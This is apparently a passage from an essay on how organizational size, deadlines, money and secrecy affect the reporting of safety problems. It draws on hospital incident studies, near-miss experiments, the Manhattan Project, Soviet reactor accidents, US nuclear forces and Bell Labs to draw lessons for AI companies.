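Organizational form can explain only part of the openness in the study. Wards in the same hospital share an owner, a budget and a set of rules, yet their openness differed widely. In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001), Edmondson said that this was a feature of small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. An AI company could likewise have one team that discusses its failures freely and another that hides them, and a single score for the company's culture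 would average the two.

A much larger study supports the point about counting. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed about 5.9 million reports from 148 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals. Staff filed about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005 and almost 1.1 million in 2013 alone. This more than sixteenfold rise almost certainly came mostly from staff reporting a larger share of incidents, not from hospitals becoming more dangerous.

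For 2011 the researchers compared each trust's reports per 100 admissions with other facts about it:

| What they compared with the reporting rate | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 |
| Number of beds | −0.07 |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 |
| Staff had reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 |
| Staff said the trust encouraged reporting | 0.26 |
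| Staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

The correlations in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from zero, and the others are weak. The pattern still fits Edmondson's explanation, since the reporting rate correlated with the trust's attitude to reports but had no visible link with how many patients died. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, as regulators were then doing. Their evidence does not show that the reports are worthless, because most hospital deaths have nothing to do with the incidents that staff report, so even a good measure of incidents might not track the death rate.

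The row for beds is the best direct evidence here on the size of a whole organization, and it doesn't support the idea that big organizations get fewer reports relative to their workload. But a large hospital may simply have more wards, each with the usual number of people.

The number of reports is roughly the number of problems multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. If an AI company has 100 serious problems in a year and its staff report 60% of them, it will have 60 reports. A rival with 200 problems, whose staff report 10% of them, will have 20. An outsider who relied on the count would think the rival was three times as safe, even though it has twice as many problems. A company under pressure to lower its count can also do so by discouraging staff from reporting problems.

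An independent search, like the chart reviews in the hospital study, can help separate the number of problems from the share that staff report. Suppose auditors read a random sample of an AI company's test logs and find 40 problems, of which staff had already reported 10. That suggests a reporting rate of 25%, so if staff filed 50 reports over the year, the company probably had about 200 problems. This estimate will be too low if auditors mostly find the obvious problems, because staff are more likely to have reported those.

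### Lucky escapes

People have to recognize a problem before they can report it, and they can easily mistake a near miss for a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped avert failure. They asked a group of students and a group of NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. Both groups rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who had failed.

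In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on the chance of failure, but gave only some of them an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it felt safer and were more inclined to choose the riskier option.

A small calculation helps show what is wrong with this. Suppose a company thinks its release process is equally likely to be sound or unsound. With a sound process, 1% of releases end in disaster and another 3% in a near miss. With an unsound one, the figures are 20% and 40%. Before it releases anything, the company should put the chance of disaster at 10.5%, the average of 1% and 20%. Then a release goes wrong, and an engineer who happens to be awake at 3 a.m. stops it in time. If the company records only that no disaster occurred, its estimate for the next release falls to 9.5%. If it records the same event as a near miss, its estimate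 rises to 18.7%, because near misses are much more likely with an unsound process.

The way people hear a near miss described can also change their reaction. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the summary of a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes. The later paper found that people underestimated the danger when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. Expertise offers little protection, since according to Newswise both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss.

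These were mostly choices on paper, and a real project team might include someone who argues with the lucky manager. The experiments also did not vary a project's size, funding, publicity or secrecy. Tinsley has since argued that bad leadership explains some failures to learn from near misses, but that more basic psychological causes also contribute. If so, a patient and well-funded project would be prone to the same mistake.

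Other research suggests that organizational form still has some influence. Pilots who answered to supervisors in an organization were less likely to think about what they could have done better, and they learned less from what had happened, both in flight simulator experiments with novices and in real pilots' accounts of dangerous incidents in a NASA database. People who expect a superior to judge them have a reason to look for explanations other than their own mistakes. An AI team that must defend each incident to an executive may do the same.

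In the extra-paragraph experiment, the people who knew more made the riskier choice, which also complicates the case against secrecy. Telling another team that a model "caused no harm in six months of internal use" could lead that team to take more risk unless the message includes how often someone had to intervene.

### Deadlines and busy staff

The US Food and Drug Administration has target dates for deciding on new drugs. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before these dates had safety problems on the market more often than drugs approved at other times. Agency officials challenged the data behind this result, so the size of the effect is unsettled.

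Even with perfect data, the comparison could mislead, because reviewers can approve an obviously good drug early, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline will include more doubtful ones. Those might cause more trouble later even if nobody had hurried. A fairer comparison is with drugs approved just after the deadline, since these were also hard to decide about. If the risk drops sharply after the deadline, haste becomes a more plausible explanation.

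Officials who miss a legal target face complaints from drug companies and legislators. Their position resembles that of an AI company that has announced a launch date. However, a drug reviewer gains nothing from sales of the drug, while the people who decide whether to release an AI model often own shares in the company that sells it. The pressure to approve could therefore be stronger in an AI company.

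Time pressure can also stop warnings before anyone writes them down. Researchers watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing and saw about one failure per nurse per hour, such as a missing medicine or piece of equipment. In 93% of cases the nurse worked around the problem, for instance by borrowing supplies from the next ward, which might then run short. Nurses acted on the cause in only 7% of cases, even though the researchers counted telling anyone even remotely able to fix it as acting on the cause.

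The nurses were experienced and committed. The researchers blamed the shortage of spare time and the belief that a competent nurse copes alone and does not bother busy colleagues. They did not compare these nurses with others who had more time, so they could not say how much the shortage contributed. An engineer on an AI project might similarly restart a crashing safety test until it passes. The release would then go ahead on time without anyone learning that the test is unreliable. This could happen even if managers never suppressed warnings, because the engineer would not have raised one.

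### Money

Rose (1990) found that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. An airline also loses passengers and money after a crash, so a convincing test has to use profits from before the accidents. Bad management may also cause an airline both to lose money and to neglect maintenance, in which case extra funding would not make it much safer.

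Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied workplace injuries, which are far more common than plane crashes, and found more of them at firms that had trouble financing themselves. This fits the calculation in the previous section, in which waiting costs a company more when it is short of cash. Safety spending is also easy to postpone, since a firm that delays replacing a worn machine guard saves money today and may have no accident for years.

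Caskey and Ozel (2017) found higher injury rates at firms whose profits only just met stock market analysts' published forecasts than at other firms. Firms that beat the forecast easily had no need to strain, and firms that missed badly may have given up trying, so those that barely met it are the most likely to have cut spending or hurried their workers. This is the closest any of these studies comes to examining publicity pressure, because everyone can see the forecast and investors punish firms that fall short. The effect is hard to separate from a simpler explanation, that a last-minute rush of orders brought in the profits and tired out the staff.

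Injury figures, like error reports, depend on what people are willing to report. A firm desperate to meet a target might cause more injuries and also discourage workers from reporting them, in which case the published figures would understate the effect of financial pressure. Serious injuries are harder to hide than errors, though, because the worker needs a doctor.

Howell and colleagues found that English hospital trusts with more clinicians per bed had fewer reports of harm to patients but about as many reports of near misses. This hints that patients there were harmed less often, since staff who were less willing to report should have reported fewer of both. But they did not find the same benefit from extra nurses, and they tested enough relationships that one or two would look significant by chance.

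Together, these studies make it likely that shortage of money reduces safety in ordinary businesses. They are less informative about how long a project's funders will wait. An AI company can have billions of dollars in the bank and still need to impress investors within months, so evidence from airlines' profit margins would be a poor guide to the company's position.

### What carries over to AI companies

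Economists can study workplace injuries because they are common. An employer with 40,000 workers and five injuries a year per hundred workers has 2,000 injuries a year, and a 10% rise would stand out from chance within a year. Disasters are too rare to study this way. To have an 80% chance of telling a company with a 1% risk of disaster per release from one with a 2% risk, a statistician would need about 2,300 releases from each. No AI company will make that many major releases under the same management.

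Injuries may also have different causes from disasters. A worker next to an unguarded saw can see the danger and has a strong personal reason to complain. The victims of a faulty AI model may be strangers to the team that tested it, living in another country. Financial pressure could therefore do more damage in an AI company than in a factory, because the employees don't expect to be hurt themselves. It could also do less damage, if customers and regulators watch AI releases more closely than factory equipment.

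The behaviour of people who notice a problem carries over better, because a student's hesitation at an intercom and the good marks for a lucky project manager don't depend on the technology. These effects are also much easier to measure than disasters. An AI company could plant known faults in its test results, much as security departments send staff fake phishing emails, and record whether anyone reports them and how soon. It could randomly vary whether two or twenty people receive each fault, whether the release is one week or two months away, and whether the recipients may discuss the result with other teams. About 40 planted faults in each condition would usually be enough to distinguish an 80% chance that someone reports a fault from a 50% chance.

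Such a trial would directly test the effects of size, deadlines and secrecy inside frontier AI projects. It would provide little evidence about funding, which managers cannot assign at random. Staff who know about the trial may also look harder than usual for faults, or mistake a real fault for another drill.

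## Secrecy and dissent in state weapons and nuclear programmes

Governments have in effect experimented with how much people may know about a dangerous project, which psychologists have not done. The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its workforce peaked at about 125,000 in June 1944, according to Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Managers kept most of these people from knowing what they were making. Participants later wrote memoirs and the government opened many of its files, so historians can often trace who knew of a danger, whom they told and what happened next.

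Some people in such programmes warned that equipment might kill someone by accident, while others objected to using a weapon that worked as intended. Officials who welcomed warnings about accidents could still ignore objections to a weapon's use, so evidence about how they treated one is a poor guide to how they treated the other.

### Green water at Oak Ridge

Los Alamos, a laboratory in New Mexico, designed the bomb. Oak Ridge, a group of huge plants in Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. By Ord's figures, Oak Ridge took 60% of the project's money and Los Alamos 4%. The Army wanted all knowledge of the bomb to stay at Los Alamos. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and the workers under them did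 not know what they were doing.

The danger was discovered because of an unrelated problem. Staff at Oak Ridge kept making mistakes measuring how much uranium-235 their samples contained, and written instructions from Los Alamos did not help. The physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there in person. The Army objected that this would break its policy on information, but eventually let him go. In the plant, he saw workers wheeling a tank of green liquid, uranium nitrate dissolved in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would, and he asked whether it wouldn't explode.

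The Army had considered this. Its officers knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons, and that slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. A bare metal sphere of uranium-235 must weigh about 50 kg to sustain a chain reaction, but less than 1 kg can be enough in water. Feynman said the plant would have blown up, but a burst of radiation that killed the people nearby was more likely than a bomb-like explosion.

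Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, told Segrè to go through the whole Oak Ridge plant and note where uranium would collect. One group at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts of uranium in solution, and Feynman's group did the same for dry powder in boxes. The leader of the other group caught pneumonia, so Feynman, who was in his twenties, took both sets of results to Oak Ridge. He found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large stacks of boxes in one room, but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

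Workers only had to keep the boxes further apart and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. A colonel wanted Feynman to give them these rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that nobody could obey the rules without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and gave permission.

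Once they knew the physics, the engineers at Oak Ridge set up groups to make their own calculations and redesigned the plant so that no single stuck valve could cause a dangerous build-up. Feynman came back a few months later to check the blueprints, which he could not read. He pointed at a symbol and asked what would happen if that valve got stuck, mainly to find out whether the symbol meant a valve. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and found that they had missed a valve that could cause a build-up if it stuck.

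Before Segrè's visit, nobody could have raised this concern, because nobody who knew the physics also knew how Oak Ridge handled the uranium. Segrè went only because Oak Ridge had measured its samples incorrectly. The story comes from a talk Feynman gave about thirty years later, in which he is the hero, so the dialogue may be embellished. But the hazard was certainly real. In 1958, long after everyone concerned knew about it, enriched uranium solution ran into a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that irradiated eight workers.

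Feynman also thought that secrecy made people work badly. A group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they finished nine in three months. But Feynman had just replaced a leader who had become engrossed in playing with the machines, and the group had learned to run several problems at once. Some of the ninefold gain must have come from these changes.

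### The colloquium at Los Alamos

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security" in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). Oppenheimer thought physicists could not design a bomb that way. Groves objected to the regular colloquium at which the scientific staff discussed the whole laboratory's problems, but Oppenheimer defended it.

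They were arguing mainly about speed, but Ord's history suggests that sharing information also helps people find mistakes. For two years, American scientists assumed that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, until British scientists corrected them. Such a bomb would have fizzled because the heat would have blown the uranium apart too early. The British had mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, and the Americans corrected them. The Germans made the same mistake about graphite, but nobody corrected them. Sharing between allies was not enough if one official withheld the results. Lyman Briggs, who then ran the American effort, kept a crucial British report from his own scientists for months.

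Openness at Los Alamos seriously weakened security. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union detailed knowledge of how to set off a plutonium bomb. Groves's fears were therefore well founded, even though his rules had endangered the workers at Oak Ridge.

People at Los Alamos still deferred to rank even when they were allowed to talk. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, whom almost everyone there revered, asked to see Feynman early one morning before meeting the senior scientists. Bohr's son explained that Feynman was the only one who would tell Bohr when an idea was crazy.

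### Two deaths among experts

Some of the Los Alamos staff, who understood chain reactions as well as anyone, took risks that they would have condemned at Oak Ridge. On the evening of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking heavy metal bricks, which reflected neutrons back into a ball of plutonium, to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He was working without another scientist, which was against the rules. His instruments showed that one more brick would be too many, but he dropped it onto the stack as he pulled it away, and he died 25 days later.

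Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment with the same ball of plutonium. He lowered a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over it and kept the gap open with the blade of a screwdriver instead of the spacers he should have used. He had done the demonstration many times, and the physicist Enrico Fermi had reportedly told him that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing it. This time the screwdriver slipped. Slotin knocked the beryllium away at once, probably saving some of the seven other people in the room, but he died nine days later.

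Vaughan's normalization of deviance fits Slotin's case well. Each success with the screwdriver made the next attempt seem more ordinary, and his skill made him confident and gave the others in the room a reason not to object. Secrecy cannot explain his death, since he and his colleagues knew what would happen if the gap closed. Neither can the war, which had been over for months. Los Alamos had begun planning remote-controlled equipment after Daghlian's death, but it did not stop hands-on experiments until after Slotin's.

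A small expert team with no layers of management and no compartmentalized information can still ignore a danger that all its members can see. Such teams are not necessarily more careless than large ones. Nobody has counted how many of them stopped a colleague in time, and those cases are harder to find because nobody died.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer led a small group studying bomb designs. One member, Edward Teller, pointed out that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the fire around the world. Some of Teller's colleagues did not take this seriously, but Oppenheimer did, and reported it to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to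 accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk.

The physicists immediately checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Such a fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. They calculated both rates, using assumptions that favoured ignition, and Teller himself came to agree that the air would lose energy too quickly. The formal write-up, report LA-602, dates from August 1946, a year after the first test explosion. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that the report's calculations showed losses exceeding gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains is lowest, about 1.6 to 1, at temperatures that no bomb then planned could reach.

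The project heeded this concern. Teller was a prominent physicist and Oppenheimer could order the calculation himself, so no junior colleague had to fight for it. Checking took only a few experts' time and did not delay the bomb. The German programme may have handled a similar worry less well. Hitler occasionally joked about scientists setting the globe on fire. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, remembered asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might run out of control and never getting a final answer.

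Ord is less impressed with the Americans. Because of wartime secrecy, no outsider reviewed the calculation, so it got less external scrutiny than a typical academic paper. The people who checked it also wanted the bomb to work. Ord compares it with the Castle Bravo test in 1954, when Los Alamos scientists predicted an explosion of 5 megatons and got about three times as much because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Since they made this error after years of work on a problem they knew better, he argues, nobody should have been more than 99% confident that they were right about the atmosphere.

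The comparison is a little unfair, because the Bravo team was making a best estimate, while the atmosphere team made every assumption it could think of that favoured ignition. Only a large error in the wrong direction would have mattered in the atmosphere team's calculation. But Ord's proposed remedies would have taken very few resources. The project could have asked one separate group of cleared physicists to argue that ignition was possible and another to work out the answer from scratch, with both working in secret.

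### Objections to using the bomb

In 1941, President Roosevelt reserved decisions about atomic policy for a small committee. Ord writes that Vannevar Bush, who supervised the scientists, then told them not to consider, discuss or suggest policy, but many did so anyway.

Bohr had the best access to the people who could act on his argument. He thought that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to avoid an arms race. In 1944 he put this to Roosevelt, who seemed persuaded, and then to Winston Churchill, who was not. That September the two leaders rejected the idea and treated Bohr as a security risk, agreeing to have his activities investigated in case he leaked secrets to the Russians.

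A committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, finished the Franck Report on 11 June 1945. It argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Franck took it to Washington the next day, hoping to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, but was told that Stimson was away and left it with an aide. Compton, who ran the Chicago project, attached a note criticizing the report for not mentioning the lives that the bomb might save. On 16 June, a panel of four leading scientists, including Compton and Oppenheimer, advised the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. People who had helped to build the bomb therefore did consider the proposal, but only briefly.

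On 17 July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard had done more than anyone to interest the American government in atomic weapons, because he feared that Germany would build them first. Compton passed the petition to the Army on 24 July, and Groves had it the next day, but it did not reach Stimson's office until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. There is no sign that Truman saw it. Ord blames James Byrnes, the secretary of state, for stopping it, but Szilard's meeting with Byrnes took place two months earlier and concerned a previous appeal.

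Secrecy made this kind of delay effective. The Army had classified the petition, so the signers could not go to the newspapers. Teller later said that Oppenheimer, who had fought for open discussion of physics at Los Alamos, had talked him out of circulating it there. Ord writes that Groves afterwards took action against Szilard and dismissed many of the signers. That would count as suppression, although the laboratories were also cutting staff as the war ended.

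Secrecy also kept scientists from learning facts that might have led them to object. Many had joined because they feared a German bomb, but in 1942 Germany had given up any serious attempt to build one. Ord thinks that some might have stopped work had they known. Joseph Rotblat did leave Los Alamos, at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans had no such programme. He recounted in *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985) that colleagues were told he was worried about his wife in Poland, and that he had to agree not to discuss his reasons with them, which made his departure exit without voice in Hirschman's terms.

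The record does not show that more openness would have changed the decision, since Truman might have read the petition and still disagreed. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that July, 46% favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender, and only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Teller's worry about the atmosphere also had an advantage over Szilard's petition, because everyone at Los Alamos wanted to avoid destroying the world, whereas Szilard was questioning what Groves had been appointed to deliver.

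### What Soviet operators did not know

Soviet officials concealed accidents at nuclear power stations even from people who ran other stations of the same kind. At least thirteen serious reactor accidents preceded Chernobyl, according to a book passage quoted in *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, and the industry's managers and operators could not find out about them.

An accident happened in Leningrad on 30 November 1975, in the first reactor of the type later used at Chernobyl. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. The ministry that had designed the reactor also ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. It set up a commission whose members understood that the design was at fault. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the country's leading nuclear laboratory, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. A later Soviet inquiry, whose findings the IAEA published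 with its own in 1992, found that nobody had told the people in charge of operating such reactors the real causes of the accident. Until 1984 the regulator was a division of the ministry that had designed the reactors.

The operators did get a new rule, which required them to shut the reactor down if the "reactivity margin" fell below 15 rods. The margin is roughly the number of control rods still inside the reactor to restrain it. According to an account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl thought the rule existed to help them keep power even across the reactor. They did not know that with too few rods inside, the emergency shutdown could itself be dangerous. They had a safety rule without the physics behind it, the situation Feynman had refused to create at Oak Ridge. On the night of the accident the margin fell to about 8 rods. The IAEA group thought the operator probably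 did not know the figure, which the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate.

Another fault, discovered in late 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, is weaker evidence against secrecy. Each control rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the rod's channel. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so for a few seconds the rod could speed up the reaction it was meant to stop. Engineers found the same effect during the start-up of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, which later exploded.

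This time the chief design engineer did inform the other plants. He proposed that operators never fully raise more than 150 of the 211 rods. Nobody imposed the limit, and "apparently the matter was forgotten". Engineers widely believed the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise, though scientists responsible for the reactor had described the fault as extremely dangerous. On 26 April 1986 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later the instruments registered a dangerous surge in power.

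Unlike the Leningrad fault, which was hidden from the operators, the Ignalina fault was announced but then neglected. Even then, nobody explained to the operators why raised rods were dangerous, so they had no reason to press for the missing limit. Secrecy may also have made neglect easier, because independent physicists could not ask in public what had become of the repairs. The designers knew how to make the repairs, since less than seven weeks after the explosion the authorities announced that all such reactors would keep their rods at least partly inserted.

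Production targets mattered too. According to IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, Chernobyl's fourth reactor started up before the end of 1983 to meet a deadline, without some of its tests. One was meant to check whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps. The staff were finally trying to complete that test when the reactor exploded. A less secretive ministry with the same targets might also have skipped the test before startup.

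### Secrecy and learning in US nuclear forces

For decades the US military had to keep thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use at short notice while preventing any accidental explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used declassified files and interviews to ask whether high-reliability theory or normal accident theory better described how the military managed this. He found a long series of close calls, although he had expected the military's money, discipline and constant training to favour high-reliability theory, the more optimistic of the two.

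One false alarm occurred during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it rang the bell that ordered nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. The alarm was meant to make the bases safer, so the incident fits Sagan's argument that backups can themselves cause accidents.

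Sagan identified four obstacles to learning from such events. The causes are often unclear, concern about blame influences investigations, those involved file inaccurate reports, and secrecy keeps other units from learning the lesson. These obstacles reinforce each other. A base commander with a career to protect may file a misleading report, and if the incident is classified, few outsiders can check it. Another base with the same faulty wiring may then not discover the problem until it has an incident of its own.

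High-reliability scholars rejected Sagan's framing of the debate. Todd La Porte, a founder of the school, replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had described how a few organizations kept accidents very rare, and had never claimed that organizations could abolish them. Sagan's supporters can answer that the theory then gives little reassurance about weapons for which a single failure could be catastrophic.

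No American nuclear weapon ever exploded by accident, and both sides could claim this as the main fact in their favour. Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes a passage in which Sagan granted that the military had done better than anyone should have expected, though worse than people knew. The clean record is weak evidence of safety, since even a 3% chance of an accidental nuclear explosion each year would have left about a one-in-four chance of getting through 45 years without one.

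Sagan could study only incidents that someone had recorded and the government had later released, and he had no similar force that shared its near misses freely to use as a comparison. His evidence is therefore persuasive about how secrecy hindered learning but weak on how much it did so.

### How far the Manhattan Project resembles an AI project

Some people now propose a single national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, so it matters how much of this evidence would apply to one. Ord advises treating the bomb's history as a source of hints. He points out that AI is not itself a weapon, that several companies are developing it, and that the world was not on the brink of total war when he wrote.

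During the war, delay meant more deaths, which helps to explain why officials had so little patience with Szilard. AI companies lack that excuse, although fear of a rival can produce some of the same urgency. In 1943 American scientists worried that Germany might poison Allied food with radioactive material, and they knew so little about the German programme that they began theoretical work on such poisons themselves. They dropped it after concluding that the Germans were unlikely to try. This is a counterexample to the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which teams that know less about each other take fewer risks. But knowing more about a rival can also intensify a race. Ord thinks Germany would very likely have expanded its own project if it had had good information about the American one in 1942.

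The Manhattan Project also had only one customer, the government, which paid for it, guarded its secrets and could prosecute anyone who revealed them. The signers of Szilard's petition had nowhere else to take it. AI researchers can join a competitor, speak to a journalist or appeal to a regulator, unless contracts or security rules forbid it. The treatment of the petition is therefore a better guide to a nationalized AI project than to a private company. The Oak Ridge case applies to both, because a company can also decide that its testers do not need to know what its engineers know.

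Feynman could calculate how much uranium was safe to keep in one room, and once he had explained the physics, the Oak Ridge engineers could too. The largest difference with AI is that nobody can make a comparable calculation of how capable a model may become before it is unsafe to let it run unsupervised on a company's computers. Sharing the physics at Oak Ridge led to rules for spacing the uranium, but telling everyone about a worrying AI test result might start an argument.

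Compartments limit people to what they need to know, so someone must first work out what that is. The Army got this wrong at Oak Ridge even though physicists at Los Alamos already had the theory. Managers of an AI project would have to decide which facts matter to the safety team before anyone understands the system well enough to say. This lack of understanding undermines the case for compartments, even if it might also seem to weaken the case for openness.

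## Funding and inconvenient findings in industrial research laboratories

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, had a dependable income and decades to do its work, whereas the Manhattan Project was racing to finish a weapon during a war. Admirers of Bell Labs often credit its success to patient funders and scientific freedom. If these also protect safety, the leaders of an AI project with patient funders should hear more warnings and act on more of them.

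### How a telephone monopoly paid for science

AT&T and its local companies ran most of the American telephone network as a regulated monopoly. Most of the local companies paid a levy on their revenues to support Bell Labs, with the approval of state regulators, according to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006). Riordan's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (2010) puts the cost of research and development at a few pennies of every dollar that customers spent on long-distance calls. Customers had no other telephone company to use, so the money arrived whether or not the researchers had a productive year. By the early 1980s Bell Labs employed about 25,000 people and spent $2 billion a year, or roughly $7 billion in today's money, according to Gertner's *What the Legendary Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026).

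This income let people work on problems for a very long time. Bell Labs researchers thought of a cellular telephone network in the late 1940s, and technicians began testing one in Chicago in the late 1970s. In *Integrity in Industrial Research*, William Brinkman (2003), a former head of research at Bell Labs, recalls asking a member of a small group how it had produced better software for simulating electronic devices than much larger groups elsewhere. After thinking about it for a couple of days, the researcher answered that the group had not needed to have something ready the next morning.

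The same monopoly allowed AT&T to delay using the researchers' findings. The historian Orville Butler (2010), replying to Riordan, wrote that AT&T often waited to introduce inventions from Bell Labs, because a monopoly could spread out their introduction to ensure an adequate return. Its products lasted about 20 years on average in the 1950s, and about six months by 1996, after a decade of competition.

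AT&T suppressed at least one technology rather than merely delaying it. In *Suppressing Innovation*, the historian Mark Clark (1993) described how Bell Labs engineers built good magnetic recorders in the 1930s, including a machine that answered the telephone and took messages. AT&T's managers kept such machines off the market because they feared that people would say less on the telephone, or use it less, if they might be recorded. The engineers had ample time and money for their research, but AT&T earned more if the public did not get the result.

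### What happened when the money ran short

The break-up of the Bell System in 1984 ended the local companies' payments and exposed AT&T to competitors. According to Riordan, research that might take more than a few years to pay off became hard to justify. The number of researchers fell only much later. Across the former Bell companies, it rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, then dropped to 1,570 in 2001, according to figures quoted by the National Research Council.

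Other large American companies were also retreating from science. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi) linked about 452,000 scientific articles to 4,068 listed companies that did research or development between 1980 and 2006. Companies with established research programmes published markedly less over time, and the decline was clearest in high-quality papers. Judging by share and takeover prices, investors placed less value on a company's science than before, though they valued its patents as much. Companies therefore had less reason to produce science themselves, even though inventions still relied on it as much as ever.

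Arora and colleagues could not rule out that companies were doing as much research as before and publishing less of it, though they thought this less likely. The difference matters for safety because a company that stops investigating its products does not learn of slow harms, while one that investigates and does not publish may be the only party that knows of them. A count of articles also does not distinguish them by subject, so it could include hundreds of Bell Labs papers on semiconductors that contained nothing embarrassing to AT&T.

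### Doubts about a star physicist

Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist, came to Bell Labs in 1998, when it belonged to Lucent Technologies, an equipment maker that AT&T had spun off two years earlier. He reported making organic materials behave as superconductors, lasers and eventually single-molecule transistors. Sarachik (2009), in *Plastic Fantastic*, counts 45 papers that he published in 2001 alone. Other physicists expected him to win a Nobel Prize, but journals later retracted his main results. The case shows how managers handled doubts about findings they very much wanted to be true, although these findings put nobody in physical danger.

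Lucent needed good news. In *Looking back on the Schön affair*, Natelson (2018), a physicist who worked at Bell Labs until 2000, recalls that Lucent's share price fell by a factor of about 40 between its peak in December 1999 and 2002. When he visited Bell Labs in January 2002, half the hallway lights were off to save electricity. Salon's *Big trouble in the world of “Big Physics”* (2002) reported that the company lost $8 billion in a single quarter that year.

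There were early grounds for doubt. In June 2000 Schön published a paper on the quantum Hall effect. Bell Labs had some of the world's leading experts on the subject, but none of them had seen the paper beforehand. An uninvolved colleague was supposed to read each manuscript before it went to a journal. Natelson's papers were reviewed this way, but he could not tell whether Schön's were. John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, thought the laboratory had forgotten or abandoned some of its old procedures, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

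By the summer of 2001, some managers were worried. They pressed Schön to help colleagues reproduce the insulating films his experiments relied on, and told him that firming up his existing results mattered more than announcing new ones. That autumn, Lucent nevertheless issued a press release in which senior managers praised his latest transistor. Cherry Murray, who directed physical science research, later told Physics Today that management had learned of problems with the work in the autumn of 2001 and had attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping.

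Sceptics outside the laboratory fared no better. According to CERN Courier's *Plastic Fantastic* (2010), a review of Eugenie Reich's book on the affair, the Nobel laureate Robert Laughlin said repeatedly that the results had to be fraudulent, but people discounted his opinion because he was known for being too sceptical. The Dutch physicist Teun Klapwijk objected to one of Schön's papers as a referee, and the journal published it anyway.

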